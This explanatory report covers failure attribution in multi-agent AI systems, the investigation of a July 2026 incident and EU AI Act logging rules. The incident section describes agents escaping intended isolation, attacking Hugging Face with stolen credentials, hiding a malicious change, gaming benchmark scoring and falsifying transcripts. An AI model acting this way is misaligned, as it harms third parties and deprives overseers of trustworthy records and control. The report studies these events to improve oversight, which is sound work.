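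Finally, every record can be accurate even when the statement it contains is false. Suppose R's model had written that it had verified the account, without checking anything. R's log, the proxy and the model provider would all have the same message. Matching their records would confirm that the model wrote it, but not that the model had verified the account.

Dai and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave the model readers the ledger along with the harness's record. On the original runs with Claude Sonnet 5, adding the ledger changed the share of runs in which each reader named the fault by about two percentage points or less. Much of what the readers cited from the ledger repeated the agent's own words. To find out whether R checked the account, an investigator would need the request R's tool sent to the bank and the bank's own record of its answer.

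## How reliably can the cause of a failure be found from the logs of many agents?

Even a complete and accurate trace of the payment may not settle which agent was at fault. R sent an account number that it hadn't verified, P told X to pay without waiting for verification, and X paid without checking. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the responsible agent and step.

### The decisive error

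Most research on failure attribution looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined it formally. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with one agent's mistake at one step corrected. The mistake is decisive if

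*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

Calling a mistake decisive is a claim about τ′, a run that never happened, but the trace records only τ. If R had said in its first message that the account was unverified, P might have waited or told X to pay anyway.

The claim also depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the actions after the correction are adjusted to be correct too. In a real system, the same agents would carry on and could make new mistakes, so correcting one step might only change the probability of success.

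Benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If P's job includes checking R's work, R's mistake was still recoverable when P received it, so the decisive step is P's failure to check. Under the first definition, the decisive step is R's message, provided that correcting it would have prevented the failure. Two careful annotators could therefore blame different agents while agreeing on every event in the trace.

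### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a dataset that most later tests build on. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were answering questions, often by searching the web or reading files. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and each system supplied one failed run. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a five-agent system that people designed.

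Three experts spent about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, labelling the responsible agent and step in each run. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion.

The team then tested three ways of using a language model to find the same labels:

1. **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
2. **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
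3. **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

The model named the right agent in at most 53.5% of failures and the right step in at most 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Magentic-One's logs averaged about 52 steps, compared with 9 for the other systems, and the model named the right step in at most 8.8% of its failures.

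### What fuller traces add

The logs in the Who&When benchmark contain what each agent wrote but not the prompts and other inputs it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from these logs. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, by recording every request to the models and every reply. It contains 220 failures from three systems, along with the software needed to rerun them.

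The table shows how well a model did with different amounts of information. The model could search the records and had the correct answer to the task.

| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system configuration | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace, with the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

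Using the full trace instead of outputs alone raised step-level accuracy by 13 percentage points, a 76% relative improvement. Rerunning the system added only 3 more points, a further 10% relative improvement. When the model had the full trace but not the correct answer, it named the right step in 26% of cases.

These results are a reason to record agents' inputs, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. Without those inputs, P would appear to have ignored R's warning even if P's harness had cut the warning from the prompt.

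### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 try to follow an error through the log instead of asking a model to read it from beginning to end. CHIEF, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, turns the log into a graph:

1. A model divides the run into subtasks and extracts what each agent observed, thought, did and got back. It then links steps in which one agent used another's output.
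2. The model writes success criteria for each subtask and works backwards from the end, looking for subtasks, agents and steps that fail them.
3. It clears steps that only passed on an earlier error, as well as errors that a later step put right.

In the payment case, the criteria for the subtask "find the account" might include confirmation from the bank. R's work would fail that criterion, and P's instruction might then count as passing on R's error.

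*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also builds a graph, linking two steps if a model judges that the first was both necessary and sufficient for the second. A model then corrects the log up to a chosen step and predicts how the corrected run would have ended. The paper reports improvements in step-level accuracy of up to 8.27% over earlier methods.

Both methods assess τ′ without running it. If the model incorrectly predicts that P would have waited for verification, its counterfactual test will contain the same error.

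*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which shortens the log before another method analyzes it. DuoTrace uses a neural network trained to reconstruct the steps of successful runs. The network reconstructs unusual steps badly, so DuoTrace keeps the 20% it reconstructs worst, together with the steps directly before and after them in the call tree. Averaged over six attribution methods, this raised accuracy on Who&When by 11.2 percentage points for agents and 7.7 for steps. The best combination paired DuoTrace with CORRECT, a method that uses patterns from past errors, and named the right agent in 72.3% of failures and the right step in 50.0%.

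The DuoTrace paper acknowledges that an unusual step isn't necessarily a cause. P's instruction to pay may look like hundreds of harmless instructions, so the filter could drop it.

The software in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) instead selects steps by working back from the final result. It follows handoffs between agents and distinctive text that appears in several steps, such as an account number. For example, it could trace payment 30517724 back through P's instruction to R's message. A model then reads the selected steps, with a short overview of the whole run, and identifies the decisive one in a single call.

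### Which scores can be compared?

Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods with the same models and scoring, so the scores below, all obtained with GLM-5.3-Flash, are comparable. The last column is for LongRCA, a benchmark of much longer runs. Luo and colleagues supplied the correct task answers for Who&When but not for LongRCA, and didn't report LongRCA scores for CHIEF and DCFA.

| Method | Right agent, Who&When | Right step, Who&When | Right step, LongRCA |
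|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 61% | 10% | 1% |
| Binary search | 52% | 28% | 4% |
| Step by step | 47% | 30% | 8% |
| CHIEF | 62% | 32% | – |
| DCFA | 59% | 36% | – |
| CORRECT | 61% | 45% | 20% |
| CoLFA | 66% | 47% | 24% |

CoLFA's lead over CORRECT on Who&When was four of the 184 failures. Its lead was more convincing on LongRCA, which has 1,140 failures. CoLFA also used about a third as many tokens as CORRECT on Who&When and about a fifth as many on LongRCA. But CoLFA's developers ran the comparison, and a rival method might do better if its own developers ran it.

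A method's score can change a lot between papers. CHIEF's developers reported step-level accuracies of 52.0% on the algorithm-designed systems and 29.3% on Magentic-One, or about 45% overall, but in the rerun it got 32% with GLM and 29% with a DeepSeek model. DuoTrace's 50.0% therefore doesn't establish that it is better than CoLFA, because the two used different models and nobody has run them under the same conditions.

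Papers also differ in evaluation details that are easy to miss. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withholds the correct answer from the model, and for some rival methods it uses published scores when they are higher than the scores from its own reruns. *DeFA* (2026) also reports accuracy within one or three steps of the label, a looser test than an exact match. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, but leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly solved.

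A high score may also come from the position of the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in its tests. Many of the failures were omissions, in which a customer-service agent gave up before finishing. No single action had ruined the task, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up. Replay could confirm that a particular step had made the goal unreachable in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, the rule did about as well as chance.

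Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that ignores the text. Several published systems still clearly outperform that rule.

On Who&When, the best methods identify the right agent in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of failures and the right step in about half. On long runs, they identify the right step about a quarter of the time. This accuracy is useful for deciding where a developer should look first, but far too low for deciding who should compensate the supplier.

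### Faults outside the agents

An agent may also fail because of a fault in a tool or network. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang and colleagues describe AgentChaosBench, a benchmark containing 250 runs with one of ten injected faults and 25 runs with none. One type of fault sends a tool call to a different tool from the one the agent intended, and another alters the contents of a tool's response.

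The strongest model tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the type of fault in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten types. No model correctly named both the type and the location in more than 22% of cases. Corrupted data are especially hard to detect from one trace. For example, if a tool returned 30517789 instead of 30517724, the response could look normal.

Diagnosis works better in conventional distributed services. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 90 failures from eight public datasets of web services and similar systems. The task was to name the faulty service, container or machine, typically from about 29 candidates. When language models could investigate freely, for example by querying the data or writing their own analysis code, their first answer was correct in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 39% for the best statistical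 method and 5.5% for random guessing.

These figures are closer to agent-level than to step-level accuracy, because a method only has to name a component. The cases were also easier. A failing service usually affects many requests and changes its error rates and memory use, whereas one bad instruction from P may not show up in any such measurement. Bi and colleagues also excluded cases with several faults or with no detectable evidence of the fault, which someone investigating the payment can't do.

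### Why one log can support several explanations

A failure can involve two errors, each sufficient to cause it. Suppose R takes the supplier's account number from an outdated list. Independently, X's payment tool has a bug that replaces any number it receives with an old one saved in its settings. Either error alone would send the money to the wrong account.

| R's number | X's payment tool | Does the supplier get the money? |
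|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Faulty | No |
| Corrected | Faulty | No |
| Wrong | Corrected | No |
| Corrected | Corrected | Yes |

If the rest of the run stays the same, correcting either error alone does not change the outcome, so neither error is decisive. Under the Who&When definition, all later actions also become correct, so R's error is decisive and the faulty tool is not blamed. Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most, but here both reductions are zero.

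A fairer method considers every combination of corrections and divides the credit using what economists call Shapley values. R and X would each get half. Ten suspected errors would produce 1,024 combinations. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an earlier tool that uses this method, though its developer has validated it only on synthetic models.

**Errors that surface late.** R's mistake became visible within milliseconds, but many mistakes take much longer to surface. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 1,140 failures. The typical run continued for 48 steps after the first decisive error, and 28.4% of runs continued for more than 100. An agent might misread a supplier's name at step 10, build a payment schedule on it and fail only at step 110. Each step in between would look reasonable given the one before it.

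**Unrecorded shared causes.** Suppose R and P both look up an account number in a supplier database that has it wrong, but the trace records neither lookup. R sends the number to P, and P confirms it. R appears to have misled P, but correcting R's message would not have prevented the error, because P would have changed the number back to match the database.

**Interactions.** Sometimes no single step is clearly wrong. R may send numbers immediately and report problems later, while P treats a number without a warning as safe to use. Each habit is sensible alone, but changing either would have prevented the payment. Wang and colleagues give an example from Who&When in which the agents had to find something within a five-minute walk. It was unclear whether the coordinating agent had failed to pass on the limit properly or the browsing agent had ignored it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*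 (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 traces, which found that breakdowns in coordination and design did as much harm as individual models' errors.

Experts can disagree about what caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three screened experts independently labelled every step of 289 runs, and they differed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In TraceElephant, agreement before discussion was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the responsible step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

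In and colleagues conclude that models score low largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, it produced a range of explanations that matched those of different experts. Such a range helps with debugging, since an engineer can fix every weakness identified, but it is less useful for deciding liability, where somebody has to choose between the explanations.

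Comparing many logs doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of a failure either, because sampling and the choice of tasks can create false patterns. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined a set of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled test tasks. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the researchers built the set and isn't good evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

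All these methods also assume an honest record, although readers often fail to notice altered ones.

### Running the alternative

An investigator can test an explanation by replaying the run: restoring the system to its state just before the suspected mistake, changing that one step and letting the agents continue. Few studies do this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found only one paper that restored a working system partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

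*VERSE* (2026) supports the case for replay. In its experiments, reading a trace revealed the kind of failure far more reliably than it revealed which step failed.

ReplayRCA scores diagnoses by their effect. A model reads a failed run by an agent doing back-office work for an online shop, then chooses one step and a replacement action. The software then runs five trials in which it restores the shop's state, makes the replacement and lets the original agent finish. It also restarts the agent five times from the same step with the original action, as a control, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help.

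That precaution matters because 27.7% of the continuations succeeded when the software restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. However, none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

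Replay results also differed from labels. In place of a label, Canale and Soulis used the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with that choice most often, on 87% of failures, but ranked eighth at repairing the failures.

A repair can work without identifying the original mistake. If X had called the bank to check the account instead of paying, the money would have been safe, whatever R and P had done earlier. A successful replay shows that X could have prevented the loss, but whether it was supposed to depends on its assigned role.

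The change made in a replay also has to match the claim being tested. To test whether X ignored a warning because it came from another agent, the replay should keep the wording and change only the sender. The apparent source of a statement can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected false claims from their own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words were presented as coming from a user, a tool or memory.

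To test the full effect of the wrong account number, the replay must start before X used it. Removing the number from X's prompt after the payment leaves the money in the wrong account.

### What can be repeated exactly

A replay needs more than the log, and each kind of saved material makes a different part of the run repeatable.

| Saved material | What it makes repeatable | What can still differ |
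|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | The models' answers up to the changed step | Answers after the change, because the prompts are new |
| Random seeds and the current position in the random sequence | Random choices made by the company's own software | Models and services that other firms run |
| Environment snapshot | Files and databases at the chosen moment | Anything the snapshot missed, such as login data held in memory |

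A seed is the starting value from which software generates a fixed sequence of apparently random numbers. In a test without a language model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that saving the seed isn't enough to reproduce a run. They took snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, restored five copies of each with the same seed, and let them continue. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20%.

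The original run had already used part of the random sequence, but the copies started from a different position in it. When that position was also restored, all 24 copies matched the original. An investigator should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original run before trusting a changed one, because copies can agree with each other and still differ from the original.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from all 71 failures in an older set of agent runs. With the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs produced the same printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the difference came from text about when login tokens expired. When only the database changes and test results had to match, 66 runs matched without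 the resets and 70 with them.

A replay that passes all these checks can still behave differently afterwards. In one run, the two restored versions had the same output and database contents, but one had used 20 login tokens and the other had reused a single token. Liu and Lu then logged out the current token and tried to create a playlist with the first token. This worked in the version with 20 tokens but failed in the other, where the logout had cancelled the only token.

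To replay the payment without moving real money, the company would also need a simulated version of G. G's firm may not share enough detail to make the simulation accurate. If the company rents its models, it usually can't make them repeat their answers exactly, so it has to run each alternative many times.

### How many runs?

Suppose the task succeeds in 20% of unchanged replays and a correction raises this to 50%. To detect the difference, an investigator needs two groups of runs, one with the correction and one without. The usual approximation for the size of each group is

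*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 20% and 50%, the formula gives (2.8)² × (0.16 + 0.25) / 0.09, or about 36 runs per group. A rise from 20% to 30% would need about 290.

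Testing one step therefore takes 72 runs, and testing 100 steps takes 7,200. If each run lasted two minutes, a single failure would take ten days of computing to analyze. Sharing one group of uncorrected runs across all the steps would cut the total to about 3,600, but the success rate without a correction may depend on where the run restarts.

With 100 tests at the 5% level, about five harmless steps would appear to matter by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests prevents most of these false alarms but raises the number of runs needed to 86 per group, or 17,200 in total.

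An approach that needs fewer runs is to have a model read the log first, then replay only the causes it considers most likely. Three candidates would need 216 runs. The true cause may not be among them, a serious risk on long runs, where the best methods' first choice is wrong about three times out of four.

ReplayRCA's five runs per group are enough to compare averages over 62 failures, but they reveal little about any single failure. In one example, a corrected email led to success in five of five runs, compared with one of five for the placebo. If the correction had no effect, the probability of a difference at least that extreme would be about 5%, according to an exact statistical test. Another model's version of the email led to success in four of five runs, for which the probability is about 21%.

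Even thousands of replays wouldn't fully settle whether the correction would have saved this particular payment. If they established that the correction raises the success rate from exactly 20% to exactly 50%, then out of 100 runs, 80 would fail without it and 50 would succeed with it. At most 20 of those 50 would have succeeded anyway, so the correction would prevent between 30 and 50 of the 80 failures. The chance that it would have saved this payment is therefore between 38% and 63%, and more replays can't narrow that range.

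## What did the investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack show about agents' records?

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate through a shared software store, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored. Because the agents weren't supposed to communicate, nobody had set up a trace to link them. Investigators had to build one afterwards from whatever records existed.

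### What the investigators had

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

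By the last visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the part of the store used as the main message board. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The investigators could describe the terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the others.

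The investigators got most of the transcripts only because they measured what was missing. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators had transcripts from the writers of only three. OpenAI searched again and found six, then traced about 25% of a larger sample of about 300 attack messages. It had earlier chosen not to assemble a broader set because of the time it would take, but it now supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

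An auditor with only the first 285 transcripts could have verified them all and still missed most of the attack. The board revealed the gap because it was a separate record of the same messages.

### Rebuilding the messages

The 1.2 million entries contained far fewer messages, because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators used text patterns to group the pieces, put them in order and try to decode the result. They identified 5,855 files and about 63,000 other messages, and could decode 4,489 of the files. They also used the patterns to sort entries into types such as questions, results and coordination. About 82,000 entries fitted no type, and most of these were probably stray pieces of files.

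Many messages made little sense out of context, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read each section of every transcript and pick the most important messages the agent had written or read. They then matched messages in the writers' transcripts with the same messages in the readers' transcripts. Each match puts two events in order without a clock because, by Lamport's rule, a message is sent before it is received.

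This second collection contained about 110,000 messages, more than the board itself seems to have held. The investigators think this is mainly because the collection included messages that agents tried and failed to post. A transcript can therefore show that an agent tried to send a message without showing that anyone could have received it.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work. It was so poor at distinguishing attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scoring that the investigators merged the two groups. Other results depended on how the investigators worded a category. The share of agents interested in altering their transcripts was at least 20% under a strict definition and about 50% under looser ones.

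### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those in the time available. The investigators instead looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times in between by counting steps.

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:10 at step 220. The method puts step 205 a quarter of the way through the interval, at 10:02:30. But if step 201 took nine minutes and the others were quick, step 205 happened just after 10:09.

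To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. The largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions. Compared with these, the times that agents had seen were accurate to within a few seconds, and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

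That is good enough to follow an attack over several days, but it would be useless for the payment case, which lasts 22 ms. Even in this investigation, some events remained out of order. One apparent falsification seemed to come before the message board existed. The investigators think the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event wasn't a falsification.

### Tracing who assigned what

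On the last visit, the investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages and searched the larger set of transcripts for the agents that wrote them. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that wrote the message, and for six more they found a likely writer. They concluded that agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That is plausible, but 99 out of 100 is also statistically compatible with a true share just under 95%. Many transcripts were incomplete, so the investigators estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

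The investigators used the matched messages to follow assignments from one agent to another. If agent A gave B a task and B passed part of it to C, they traced C's work back to A. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received at least one assignment that led back to this coordinator. Wijk and colleagues published the resulting tree of assignments in the web version of their report.

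With a sample of 30, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. An agent that received an assignment may not have acted on it. The same coordinator sent some assignments for the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents led it, so the figure doesn't mean that one agent directed the attack.

Individual links could be less certain than they appear in the tree. The investigators say the agent that found working Hugging Face credentials was probably acting on another agent's orders. They inferred this from its reasoning, which mentioned needing to report to that agent, but they left OpenAI's offices before they could check.

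Names were also a problem, because any agent could post under any name. With the fuller set of transcripts, the investigators could trace almost any message to its writer, and they found that a name usually belonged to one agent. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted as another, some agents began to sign their messages. By the end of the day at least 19 had published keys, and they had signed 429 messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but nothing tied the name to a particular agent. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

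### Errors the investigators acknowledge

Most transcripts were extremely long, so models did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues describe several mistakes the models made. One model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice either error for some time, and they expect that others remain.

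The models also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The model that summarised this didn't make the deception clear. A second model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first model might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

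GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this analysis and had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and every case the investigators found was small in scale. The true percentage is probably higher, because the search missed at least one case they already knew about.

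### Three accounts of the same attack

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. The times below are in UTC.

| Event | Investigators | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents begin leaving messages in the rebuilt store | By 17:00, 8 July | 16:01, 8 July |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40, 10 July | 09:41, 10 July |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | About 04:40, 11 July | 04:38, 11 July |
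| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | About 16:00, 11 July | 16:07, 11 July |

The close match supports the investigators' method of estimating times, but it doesn't independently confirm the events. OpenAI supplied the investigators' data and drew on their findings for its own report. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details of the attack.

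The accounts differ on other points. The investigators say that the agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says 14. OpenAI also says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read logs other than these transcripts, but neither report settles this. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

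Hugging Face's evidence is more independent because the company began its investigation before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. On 27 July the company published a full timeline, which Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline groups the actions into 6,280 clusters, and the busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions. The investigators found that activity on the message board also peaked that day. All three accounts date the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems to between 11 and 13 July.

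Hugging Face's count includes 4,914 actions from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered those systems. Some of its evidence therefore probably came from traces the agents had left elsewhere.

Hugging Face's times for the early stages also differ from OpenAI's. The agents used a rented sandbox outside both companies as a base. Dubach reports that Hugging Face dates the first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI gives 11:34 for the first confirmed control of this kind. Ordinary clock skew is unlikely to explain a gap of seven and a half hours. The companies may mean different commands, or each may be giving the earliest one it has evidence for.

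The two companies' records had no common trace identifier, so the companies connected them through details that appeared in both. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. It also said that its investigation had turned up the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's software store.

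### What remained out of scope

The investigation did not cover the agents' use of message boards during training in May or their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also did not cover how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded.

The later break-in also makes the evidence less certain. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the store. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out because they had no transcripts from the later break-in.

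### Which gaps could better records have closed?

None of the published accounts tests this question. The table is an analysis based on the gaps they describe.

| Gap | What would probably have closed it | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | A timestamp on every action, from synchronised clocks | The order of actions very close together |
| Unclear writers and readers of messages | A log in the store of every write and read, with an identity the agent couldn't choose | Messages sent through other services |
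| Possible changes to the board before OpenAI copied it | Frequent signed checkpoints held elsewhere | Changes made between checkpoints, and what deleted messages said |
| Activity lost when an agent's environment restarted | Copying each record to another machine immediately | Anything the harness never recorded |
| False entries in transcripts | A separate record of the commands that actually ran | Anything that record didn't cover |

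Missing timestamps caused much more trouble than inaccurate clocks. Ordinary clock synchronisation would have cut errors of seconds or minutes to milliseconds, but only if the software had recorded the times. OpenAI evidently had some of the missing timestamps, since it retrieved 20.

Recorded message links would probably have saved the most work. The store would have had to create them, because agents using a forbidden channel have no reason to pass on trace context. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the forbidden messages sent through the store. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services, and the store's logs would have recorded little of that activity.

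Signatures would have helped less, because they don't expose entries that were false when written. Exposing those entries would require an independent record that the agents couldn't reach, since some had gained control of the machines their environments ran on.

Better records also help only if somebody acts on them. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents that were using the store as a message board. They advised that the test didn't need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

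### Objections to the terms

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Other critics objected that three people had too little time, couldn't test the main model, and had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. Some argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company can redact the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators back. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticised OpenAI's own account because, unlike METR's, it quotes almost none of the models' reasoning.

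The objection about scope is especially serious for the records, because agents had the greatest power to alter them on the excluded days. The objection about redaction is harder for outsiders to assess, because they have to take the investigators' word that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigation's conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement, saying that OpenAI answered their questions openly, supplied more data when they asked, and set a strong precedent for outside investigations. They also acknowledge a conflict. They knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions on the questions they were allowed to examine.

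## What do laws and draft standards require of agent logs, and what does meeting them cost?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on what OpenAI had recorded. The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to log events automatically, but its text contains little about whether those logs must be accurate, complete or hard to alter.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Under the next paragraph, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) monitor the system after its release, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses the system)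 monitor it in use.

The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. According to the text on the website of DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

Article 19, also reproduced by DATUREX, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes.

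Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence, synchronised clocks or checks for missing entries. Its wording doesn't rule out an ordinary file that administrators can edit, although a regulator could argue that such a file doesn't provide the "level of traceability" the article requires. Article 15 has separate cybersecurity rules, but they mainly cover attacks by outsiders, not an operator rewriting its own log.

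Under the July 2026 amendment to the Act, the Commission's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain data, but this can't recover events that were never recorded. The Office can also fine these companies for incomplete or misleading answers.

### Which agents does the duty cover, and from when?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The regulation didn't amend the Act's Articles 12, 19 or 26.

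Annex III classifies systems by their use, not by how independently they act. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk. The agents in the payment case probably wouldn't, even though they can send a company's money to the wrong account. G is ordinary software, so Article 12 wouldn't apply to its log either, although that log is the best evidence of the payment.

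Several exceptions narrow the duty further:

- A system with an Annex III use can escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk. The provider makes this assessment itself, but must document it and register the system.
- In products, AI used only for purposes such as convenience, automation or quality control doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
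- The July amendment moved machinery to a separate set of rules. The Commission can also limit the logging duties for other Annex I products if their own safety laws give equal protection.
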